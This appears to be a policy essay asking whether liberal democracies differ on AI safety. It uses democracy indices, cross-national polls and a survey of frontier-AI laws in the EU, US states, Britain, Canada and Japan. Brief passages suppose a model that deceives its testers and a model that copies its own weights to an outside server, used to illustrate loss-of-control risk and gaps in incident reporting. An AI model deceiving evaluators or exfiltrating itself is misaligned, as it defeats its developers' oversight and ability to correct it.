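# Do liberal democracies differ on AI safety, and does it matter which country an AI developer is based in?

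## How a country can affect the risks from AI

AI safety is the field that works to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from general-purpose systems such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The few companies that train the most capable of these systems are usually called frontier developers. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them and sometimes try to direct them, so a developer's home country might affect how dangerous its work is. Many people make the stronger claim that advanced AI is safer with companies from democracies than with those from authoritarian states. This claim assumes that democracies are similar enough on AI to count as one group, which is far from settled.

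Before the United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, British officials had to decide whether to invite China or limit the meeting to the G7 and other countries that wanted to safeguard liberal democracy. Project Syndicate's *Whose AI Revolution?*, published that year, described this as the biggest decision they faced. China did attend. Whether inviting it was wise depends on which risks one considers and on how liberal democracies differ from other countries.

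### Which countries are liberal democracies

A liberal democracy holds competitive elections and has courts, a legislature, a press and individual rights that limit the executive. In an authoritarian state, voters cannot remove the rulers through free elections, and independent limits on those rulers are weak. Most countries fall between the two, and their positions change over time.

The largest dataset on democracy comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses this data to sort countries into four classes. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but without enough fairness or enough freedom of expression and association to count as democratic.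 An electoral democracy meets those conditions. A liberal democracy does too, and also has judicial and legislative constraints on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law. V-Dem scores each country from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the quality of elections with the strength of the limits on government.

| Country | V-Dem class for 2025 | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 |
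|---|---|---|
| France | Liberal democracy (borderline, could be electoral) | 0.80 |
| Germany | Liberal democracy | 0.78 |
| Spain | Liberal democracy | 0.74 |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 0.74 |
| Canada | Electoral democracy (borderline, could be liberal) | 0.74 |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | 0.73 |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy (borderline, could be liberal) | 0.69 |
| Italy | Liberal democracy (borderline, could be electoral) | 0.64 |
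| United States | Electoral democracy (borderline, could be liberal) | 0.57 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 |

Canada and Japan have almost the same score but fall into different classes, because the classes depend on particular requirements rather than a cut-off in the overall index. The difference between them doesn't support strong conclusions.

The American result matters more. According to Nord and colleagues, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 for the first time in over 50 years. Their measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third that year, and their measure of freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The electoral measures did not change, but V-Dem reassesses most of those only in election years, so their stability is weak evidence about 2025.

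A second measure classifies countries differently. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) uses 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties to score each country from 0 to 100. The United States scored 81 for 2025, down 3 points in a year and 12 since 2005, but kept the top rating of Free. India scored 62 (Partly Free), China scored 9 (Not Free), and European Union countries averaged 90. eNCA's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* pointed out that the American score was level with South Africa's and below those of South Korea and several European allies.

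Some on the American right deride V-Dem as "Soros-funded", according to *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026), because George Soros's foundation is one of its many funders, alongside Swedish institutions, the European Commission and the World Bank. That criticism isn't about V-Dem's method. There are better reasons to be cautious about the scores, which rest largely on expert judgement and have margins of error wide enough that the United States could belong in the higher class. The two measures largely agree on the direction of change, and the American public shares some of the concern. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026) reports that most Americans think their democracy used to be a good example for other countries but has not been one in recent years.

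It seems reasonable to still count the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada as liberal democracies in the ordinary sense of the term, which allows for degrees. However, the American president now faces weaker limits than the governments of Germany or Japan. India is a disputed case, and China is authoritarian on either measure.

### Four risks, and how far each could depend on the country

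*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) is the nearest thing to an official catalogue of AI risks. The governments that met at Bletchley commissioned the series; 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers, and more than 100 experts contributed. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises the report's three groups of risk: malicious use, including crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks; malfunctions, including unreliable systems and possible loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malfunctions as cases where systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters.

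These groups sort harms by how they come about. A question about countries requires a different grouping, because a government can regulate one risk and cause another. This section separates four risks: loss of control, misuse by private actors, repression or seizure of power by a state, and war or racing between states.

Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against the intentions of everyone responsible for them and nobody can stop or correct them. The cause would be largely technical, so a training method that produces a model that deceives its testers in San Francisco would presumably do the same in London or Hangzhou. The damage could also spread beyond the country where it began. The developer's country can still matter indirectly, because it may affect how much testing the company has to do, whether its engineers can warn the public, how rushed the company is, and whether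 anyone has the authority to shut the system down.

The risk of misuse by private actors, such as a criminal group that uses a model to write malware, depends heavily on the developer's safeguards and on how it releases the model. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can download them, run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards. The developer's government could restrict such releases, but a person who misuses the model may live in another country, whose police would have to make the arrest.

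A country seems to affect the risks of repression and the seizure of power most directly. A government that faces few limits can order a developer on its territory to build tools for surveillance or censorship. In a liberal democracy, the company can challenge the order in court, journalists can report it and legislators can block the funding. But a police force can also run a surveillance programme on a model bought or downloaded from abroad, so ordinary repression depends mainly on the state that uses the system. The developer's own country would matter more if a ruling group tried to take or keep power with a system that no one else had, because the group would then need control of a frontier developer.

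The risks of war and racing depend more on relations between states than on any single state. Racing means developing AI faster, or with less caution, to stay ahead of a rival. Moving one company across a border changes which government is ahead, and could make the race less or more intense. But a democracy can race as hard as a dictatorship, and two companies in the same city also race each other for customers.

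### What counts as a developer's country

The headquarters country is the state where a developer's top management sits and whose government has the most direct legal power over it. It is easy to confuse with four other places. The first is the country of incorporation, which supplies the developer's company law and sometimes little else. Alibaba, for example, runs its business from Hangzhou through a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands. The second is any country where the developer does research, since the government there can regulate workplaces and question the people in them. The third is any country where its chips run, since whoever controls that territory can cut the power as a last resort. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which would place some of an American company's computing in a state that V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy. The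 fourth is any country where the developer sells its products, which can bind it through market-based law, meaning rules for all companies that sell there, wherever they are based.

An AI developer's headquarters, owner and research centres can be in different countries. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Gemini models, began in the United Kingdom in 2010 and was bought in 2014 by Google, a US company. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, one of its own AI research groups. According to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* page, the laboratory has its headquarters in London, about 6,000 employees, and research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland.

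Alphabet, Google's American parent, owns DeepMind through DeepMind Holdings Limited, a company registered in England and Wales. The public register entry, Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, lists the holding company as the only active controlling owner, with at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. The entry lists Alphabet only as a former controller. DeepMind reported in its accounts for 2024 that other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce, and that its management gives the Alphabet board information on business relationships, research collaborations and compliance.

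The British government has power over DeepMind's offices, researchers and managers in London, and British courts have power over the English company. The American government has power over the parent that owns DeepMind, and could use it to reach most of what happens there. If Google is counted as the developer, it is based in the United States and London is an unusually important research site. Someone who gives more weight to where DeepMind's leaders work could fairly call the developer British-American. Either way, DeepMind is not evidence of how a developer behaves under British control alone.

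OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have their headquarters in the United States. The companies closest behind them are mainly Chinese: DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI, Zhipu, ByteDance and Xiaomi in Beijing. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto are further behind.

The locations of frontier developers limit what anyone can learn about regime types. None of the 31 countries that V-Dem counted as liberal democracies in 2025 had a frontier developer headquartered there. In practice, comparing "democratic AI" with authoritarian AI means comparing just two countries, the United States and China, which differ in many ways besides their constitutions.

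### The routes from a country to a risk, and a test for them

Public opinion can affect how a country regulates AI. Where voters can remove a government, their worry about AI may lead to regulation, but only if it is strong enough to compete with concerns about prices, jobs and migration. Authoritarian rulers may also fear public anger, but they can more easily suppress or ignore it.

Law is the most visible way a country can affect the risks from AI, and democracies differ in the legal duties they place on developers. A law that applies only to companies based in a country gives that country special influence over them. If a law instead applies to every company that sells in a country, developers based in California and Beijing have the same duties when they sell there, so the headquarters country has no special influence.

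Company practice covers how developers voluntarily test models, what they choose to publish and when they choose to hold back a release. National culture or expectations at home may shape these choices, but so may founders, investors, commercial position or a lack of computing power. Of the routes by which a country can affect risk, this is the one where a fact about a company is most easily mistaken for a fact about its country.

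A home government also has powers over an AI developer that governments in its foreign markets lack. It can award or withdraw contracts, demand information, invoke emergency laws and impose export controls, which forbid or license the transfer of technology abroad. How far it can use these powers depends on the courts and on whether the company could credibly threaten to leave. A state affects the risks through its own use of AI too, in its armed forces, police and welfare offices, whether the systems are domestic or foreign. Finally, a government may be able to stop a dangerous project, but only if it learns of the project, understands the danger, has the legal power to act and uses that power in time.

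The same government power can reduce one risk from AI and increase another. A government strong enough to halt a reckless training run quickly may also be strong enough to seize the model for its own use. In that case, its power lowers the risk of losing control of AI but raises the risk of repression, so whether the country is "safer" depends on which risk is meant.

Imagining the same developer in a different country helps to show which effects depend on where it is based. Suppose Anthropic kept its staff, methods, investors and customers but moved its top management and legal seat from San Francisco to Toronto. It would have the same duties under European laws that apply to companies selling in Europe, so those duties don't depend on where its headquarters are. The US government would probably have less power to give it orders, but would still have some if its chips and most of its researchers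 stayed in the United States. If Anthropic moved to Beijing instead, more would change, including much about what the government could demand of it. It is much less clear whether its models would be any easier to control.

Nobody can run an experiment that changes only the country an AI developer is based in. Comparing American companies with Chinese ones doesn't isolate the country's effect, because the companies differ too. Some evidence comes closer, such as the effects of a single law on companies from several countries, or the behavior of one company before and after it moves or its home government changes. The last kind of evidence is available in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their headquarters since 2023 while the limits on the government have weakened.

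## What the public in different democracies thinks about AI risk

Three large polling projects compare what people in different countries think about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes the most rigorous, a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American institute. Pew asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It also asked how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults between January and April 2025, by telephone in most of the richer countries and in person in most of the poorer ones. In the United States, it put the trust question to 3,605 people in March and the question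 about concern and excitement to 5,023 people in June.

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4 for the 2025 edition of its yearly AI Monitor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI data, gives the results, including some for China. It also covers a separate poll by Ipsos and Google in 21 countries, in which people chose whether to prioritize advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or using regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. This poll is the closest thing to a cross-national measure of support for regulation, but its question is about protecting industries and doesn't mention disasters.

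The newest of the three is a poll by Public First, a London consultancy, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported on it in June.

The table below covers nine democracies. The figures on concern and on trust in one's country come from Poushter and colleagues, and the figures on trust in government and on regulation come from Stanford HAI.

| Country | More concerned than excited | Trust their country to regulate AI effectively | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly | Put regulation ahead of innovation |
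|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 44% | 31% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 50% | 48% |
| Australia | 49% | 65% | 46% | 48% |
| Canada | 45% | 64% | 40% | 48% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 57% | 39% | 46% |
| France | 35% | 47% | 42% | 35% |
| Germany | 29% | 70% | 49% | 37% |
| Japan | 28% | 41% | 32% | 33% |
| South Korea | 16% | 55% | 46% | 30% |

Americans and Italians are about three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI. These were the highest and lowest figures among the 25 countries, so democracies are at both ends of the range. The English-speaking countries are all in the upper half of the table. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also describes them as more nervous and less excited in the 2026 AI Monitor.

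Much of the difference between countries depends on how many people said they were equally concerned and excited, which was 61% in South Korea and 38% in the United States. Together with those who were mainly concerned, they make up 77% of people in South Korea, 88% in the United States and 90% in Canada, with the other six countries in between. Large majorities in all these countries therefore have some concern about AI, and the countries differ more in how many people are also hopeful. Age can matter as much as nationality. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 or over were mainly concerned, against 18% of those under 35, a wider gap than the one between the United States and South Korea.

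The two measures of trust don't agree well. Germany scores 70% on the first and 49% on the second, while Italy scores 37% and 50%. The wording may explain part of this, since a German can trust the country's institutions and still dislike the current government. The methods also differ, as Ipsos polls mostly online. The often repeated finding that Americans have the least trust in their own government's regulation of AI comes from the AI Monitor. In the survey by Poushter and colleagues, people in five countries had less trust than Americans did: Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan.

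In the table, countries where people are more worried about AI also tend to favor regulation more. India is an exception, as only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned but 54% put regulation ahead of innovation, the highest share of any country in the Ipsos and Google poll. Concern was low partly because 26% of Indians did not answer the question about it, and only 14% had heard a lot about AI.

### Democracies compared with China and Singapore

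Poushter and colleagues did not cover China or Singapore, so any comparison with those countries has to rest on the other polls. In the AI Monitor, 81% of people in Singapore, which V-Dem does not count as a democracy, trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the highest share of any country. The share was 31% in the United States and 67% in Chile, so Chile, a democracy, was much closer to Singapore than to the United States. Hungary and Turkey, which V-Dem classifies as electoral autocracies for 2025, had shares of 33% and 48%, almost the same as Japan's and the Netherlands'.

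Stanford HAI gives no Chinese figure for trust in government, but feelings about AI in China differ widely from those in the Western democracies. China had one of the two highest levels of excitement in the AI Monitor, alongside Indonesia, where voters choose the president in competitive elections. Fewer than half of Chinese respondents said AI products made them nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. In China, 78% expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done, compared with 56% across all countries.

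Public First's results also show similar attitudes under different types of government. GZERO Media reported that Nigerians were the most likely to think AI would be good for society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Vietnam is a one-party state, while the other three hold multiparty elections. The most negative answers came from the United States and Canada, then France, the United Kingdom and Germany. When Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between innovation and regulation, 47% of Singaporeans chose regulation, a share between those of Britain and Canada.

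People in authoritarian states may also give guarded answers. Telling a stranger that you distrust the government carries a risk in China that it doesn't in Canada, and even a small risk could raise the reported level of trust. Saying that an AI product is exciting or annoying is less sensitive, so the enthusiasm reported in China is probably more reliable than a Chinese figure for trust in government would be.

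Income seems to explain only some of the pattern. Rich countries have more office jobs that AI could replace, and GZERO Media reported that fear of losing white-collar and entry-level work was especially strong there. But Germany, Japan and South Korea are rich and much less worried than the United States, and Singapore is richer than any of them.

Experience of AI is a harder explanation to test. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This relationship doesn't hold between countries, since about half of both Americans and Japanese had heard a lot about AI, yet Americans were far more worried. Use of AI doesn't clearly explain the differences either. Concern remains high in the United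 States, although Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% of adults there now use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier.

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that people in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones. That seems to conflict with Poushter and colleagues, who found that people in richer countries have heard more about AI. Differences in the samples may explain the conflict. Gillespie and colleagues polled online, and as Stanford HAI pointed out, their Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. With only a few dozen countries to compare, nobody can cleanly separate the effects of income, language, region and type of government. The surveys don't rule out that type of government affects opinion, but they give little reason to think it is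 the main influence.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI, and whose models they trust

Poushter and colleagues found that across the 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The figures suggest that people don't see democracies as one trustworthy group, even in countries allied with the United States. In Germany, 71% trusted the EU but only 33% trusted the United States. In France, 21% trusted the United States and 17% trusted China. In Italy, the figures were 32% and 33%, which is no real difference.

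The gap was much larger in East Asian democracies. In Japan, 41% trusted the United States and 7% trusted China, and in South Korea the figures were 58% and 21%. In Nigeria, 79% trusted each country, while South Africans trusted China somewhat more than the United States.

These answers probably reflect attitudes to foreign countries more than views on AI rules, which few respondents can have studied. People who liked a country were much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to do so, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varied with respondents' politics. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% on the left. In Germany, supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD were far less likely than other Germans to trust the EU.

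Public First asked more directly about the developers' countries. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted models from their own country most, then models from Japan, with American models just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust, even though clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability. Few people outside Japan have used a Japanese model, so Japan's high ranking more likely reflects the country's general reputation than experience with its models.

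Many people believe that a developer's country matters. This is some evidence about which products they would accept, but not about which developers are safer. The belief also doesn't seem to change behaviour much. About 19% of respondents outside the United States said they did not trust an American model, and most people who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

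### How much of the worry is about catastrophe

A person can be mainly concerned about AI in daily life because of fake videos, a threatened job or a child's homework, without believing that AI systems could escape human control. Jobs are a large part of the concern in the United States, where 64% of adults in a 2024 survey cited by Stanford HAI expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the American public's forecasts of AI capabilities usually differed from experts' forecasts, and that the public expected slower progress in 71% of the cases where they differed. This makes it less likely that most worried Americans expect superhuman AI soon.

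Still, non-specialists also fear losing control of AI. GZERO Media reported that this was among the most common concerns in Public First's poll, along with job losses and misuse, and that many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of migration and energy security. GZERO did not give country figures for the fear of losing control, so it remains unclear whether democracies differ on the risk that matters most to AI safety researchers.

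### Whether public opinion leads to law

The strongest recent figures for American support for regulation come from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulating AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports its poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems had 86% support, with only a 5-point difference between Democrats and Republicans.

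The wording favoured mandatory standards, since their description mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative left all responsibility with users. The institute's own results show how much the choice of alternative matters. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was one under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

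Less pointed questions produce weaker support. In a 2025 survey across all 50 states, described by Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. About a third gave neither answer. In the Ipsos and Google poll, which set regulation against medical and scientific progress, Americans chose innovation by 53% to 44%. Australian opinion also varies with the question. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), from another organisation that campaigns on the issue, found that 69% of Australians preferred strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones, but a balanced approach was the most popular choice when it was offered. It seems safe to conclude that more Americans want stronger rules than weaker ones, but the 78% figure is better treated as an upper estimate.

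As of October 2026, Congress had passed no general AI safety statute, although the United States had tied for the highest concern in the 25-country survey. South Korea, where concern was lowest, has had a general AI law in force since January 2026. The EU's AI Act applies to Germany, Italy and Greece alike, even though their publics differ widely in both worry and trust. 70% of Germans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with only 22% of Greeks. This pattern suggests that public concern is not the main cause of regulation.

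This is only a rough test, because a law might calm the public and opinion might take years to influence a legislature. A better test would track opinion and law over time within the same countries. But there are reasons to expect a weak connection between the two. AI competes with other issues at elections, and many Americans have no settled view on federal regulation. Their distrust also depends partly on who is in power. In March 2025, with a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents. Such distrust may not become steady support for a new regulator, since the regulator would answer to the same government.

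State governments have been more active than Congress, and some, including California and New York, have passed laws on advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute found that half of voters wanted states to act until Congress does, another 20% wanted states to keep their own rules indefinitely, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Public opinion may therefore affect state governments more than Congress, but the poll was taken after several of those laws had passed, so it can't show that public opinion caused them.

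## What democracies require of AI developers by law

Democracies differ widely in what they legally require of frontier AI developers. As of December 2026, the European Union can fine a developer a share of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the market, while Britain and Canada have no law on frontier models. In the United States, several states have passed laws but Congress has not. Most of the existing laws apply according to where a model is offered, so a company can't avoid them just by having its headquarters elsewhere.

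The table below compares the rules for the most capable models. Most of the laws set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before anyone has tested what the model can do.

| Jurisdiction | Who has duties | Testing, reporting and audits | Power to halt a model | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
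|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk assessment, incident reports, security | Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
| United States (federal) | Companies that volunteer | Early government access, internal controls, outside auditors | No AI-specific power | None | No statute |
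| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York | Same thresholds as California | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours | None, but large developers must file a statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No, starts January 1, 2027 |
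| Illinois | Same thresholds as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit | None, but large developers must file a statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No, starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | Voluntary testing by a government institute | None | None | No such law |
| Japan | All businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Duty to cooperate with the government | None | None | Yes |
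| South Korea | Developers above 10²⁶ operations whose systems meet further conditions | Risk assessment, incident monitoring, results sent to a ministry | Ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Yes, but with a grace period for fines |
| Canada | Nobody | Voluntary code | None | None | No such law |

### The European Union

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models can skip the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

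Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, such as harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It also has to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

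A code of practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory sets out in advance how much risk it will accept, tests each model against that level and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. In many cases it must also use outside evaluators. Most large Western developers have signed at least the safety chapter, though Meta has not. A provider that doesn't sign is still bound by the duties in the Act and must show that it meets them in some other way.

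The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model directly and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. Article 93 also lets it require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, and the provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

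### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one template. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

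*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must then follow its own framework, so the state is largely enforcing promises that the company wrote, and a company that promises less has less to comply with.

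In all three states, the main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. If a new company that had raised billions of dollars but earned little revenue trained a model above the threshold, it would have reporting duties, but the state could not use those clauses to fine it for failing to report.

The three laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition is narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk, which can include harm to fundamental rights.

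Incidents that cause no harm can fall outside the reporting duty, even when they involve a loss of control. Suppose a model copied itself to an outside server and the company shut it down before it hurt anyone. The company would have to report this if the model had deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Otherwise it might not have to, because the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control apply only when someone is killed or injured. Signatories to the EU code must report a serious security breach in which a model copies its own weights within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. The European rule seems better for AI safety on this point, because a near miss may be the best warning of a harmful incident.

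New York's law is the RAISE Act. Legislators passed a stronger version in 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that version and replaced it with one much closer to California's law, though still stricter in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules on reporting and publication. A large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners, and pay a share of the office's costs, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state.

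New York has started preparing for enforcement. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a portal where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by January 1, 2027, and a new university centre that will help the office review their frameworks. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Its main addition is a yearly audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as having no equivalent in California or New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before final passage, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the company to publish a redacted copy of the report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises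 the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework requirements, which is useful but different from checking whether the model is safe. According to Wilson Sonsini, the audit and framework duties both start in January 2028, a year after most of the law.

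California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some legal protection in lawsuits over harm those models caused. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Unlike Illinois law, neither bill would have required developers to hire an auditor.

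### The federal government

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that the federal government still had no comprehensive AI law. It relies on voluntary arrangements instead.

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* presents it as a way to work with companies and strengthen the country's cyber defences. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The government had not published the framework for these reviews by September, when a coalition asked for its release in Americans for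 Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the government was testing for or what it would do about a bad result.

Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force and covers only the companies that signed. A company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Illinois will require a similar outside auditor from 2028, but with rules on the auditor's independence and a fine for companies that don't hire one.

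The bill that has come closest to a federal law is the FRONTIER Act, which one Republican and one Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it has the same compute threshold as the state laws, and the original version would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author released an outline of a new version, but her Republican partner had not agreed to the changes. The new version would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new AI models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill will lapse in early January unless the current Congress passes it. Democrats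 will then control both chambers, but Trump could veto a new bill.

The state laws are also less secure than ordinary statutes, because Congress could override them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House has also lobbied state legislators directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Republican's frontier AI bill in Utah that passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

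### Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea

Before the 2024 British election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Britain still has no such law, and the government's September 7, 2026 update on AI listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a general AI law and a single regulator. The government's AI Security Institute tests many frontier models before release, but only with the companies' permission. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, therefore has more legal duties as a frontier developer under EU and California law than under British law.

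Canada came closer to a binding law. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact AI system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to 5% of global revenue. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Canada has not replaced it, though a voluntary code from 2023 remains.

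Japan's AI promotion law imposes almost no enforceable duties. The law, which has applied in full since September 2025, creates a national AI strategy under the prime minister and directs businesses to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give guidance and advice. The law has no compute threshold, required tests or fines, though informal pressure could still affect companies that care about their relationship with officials.

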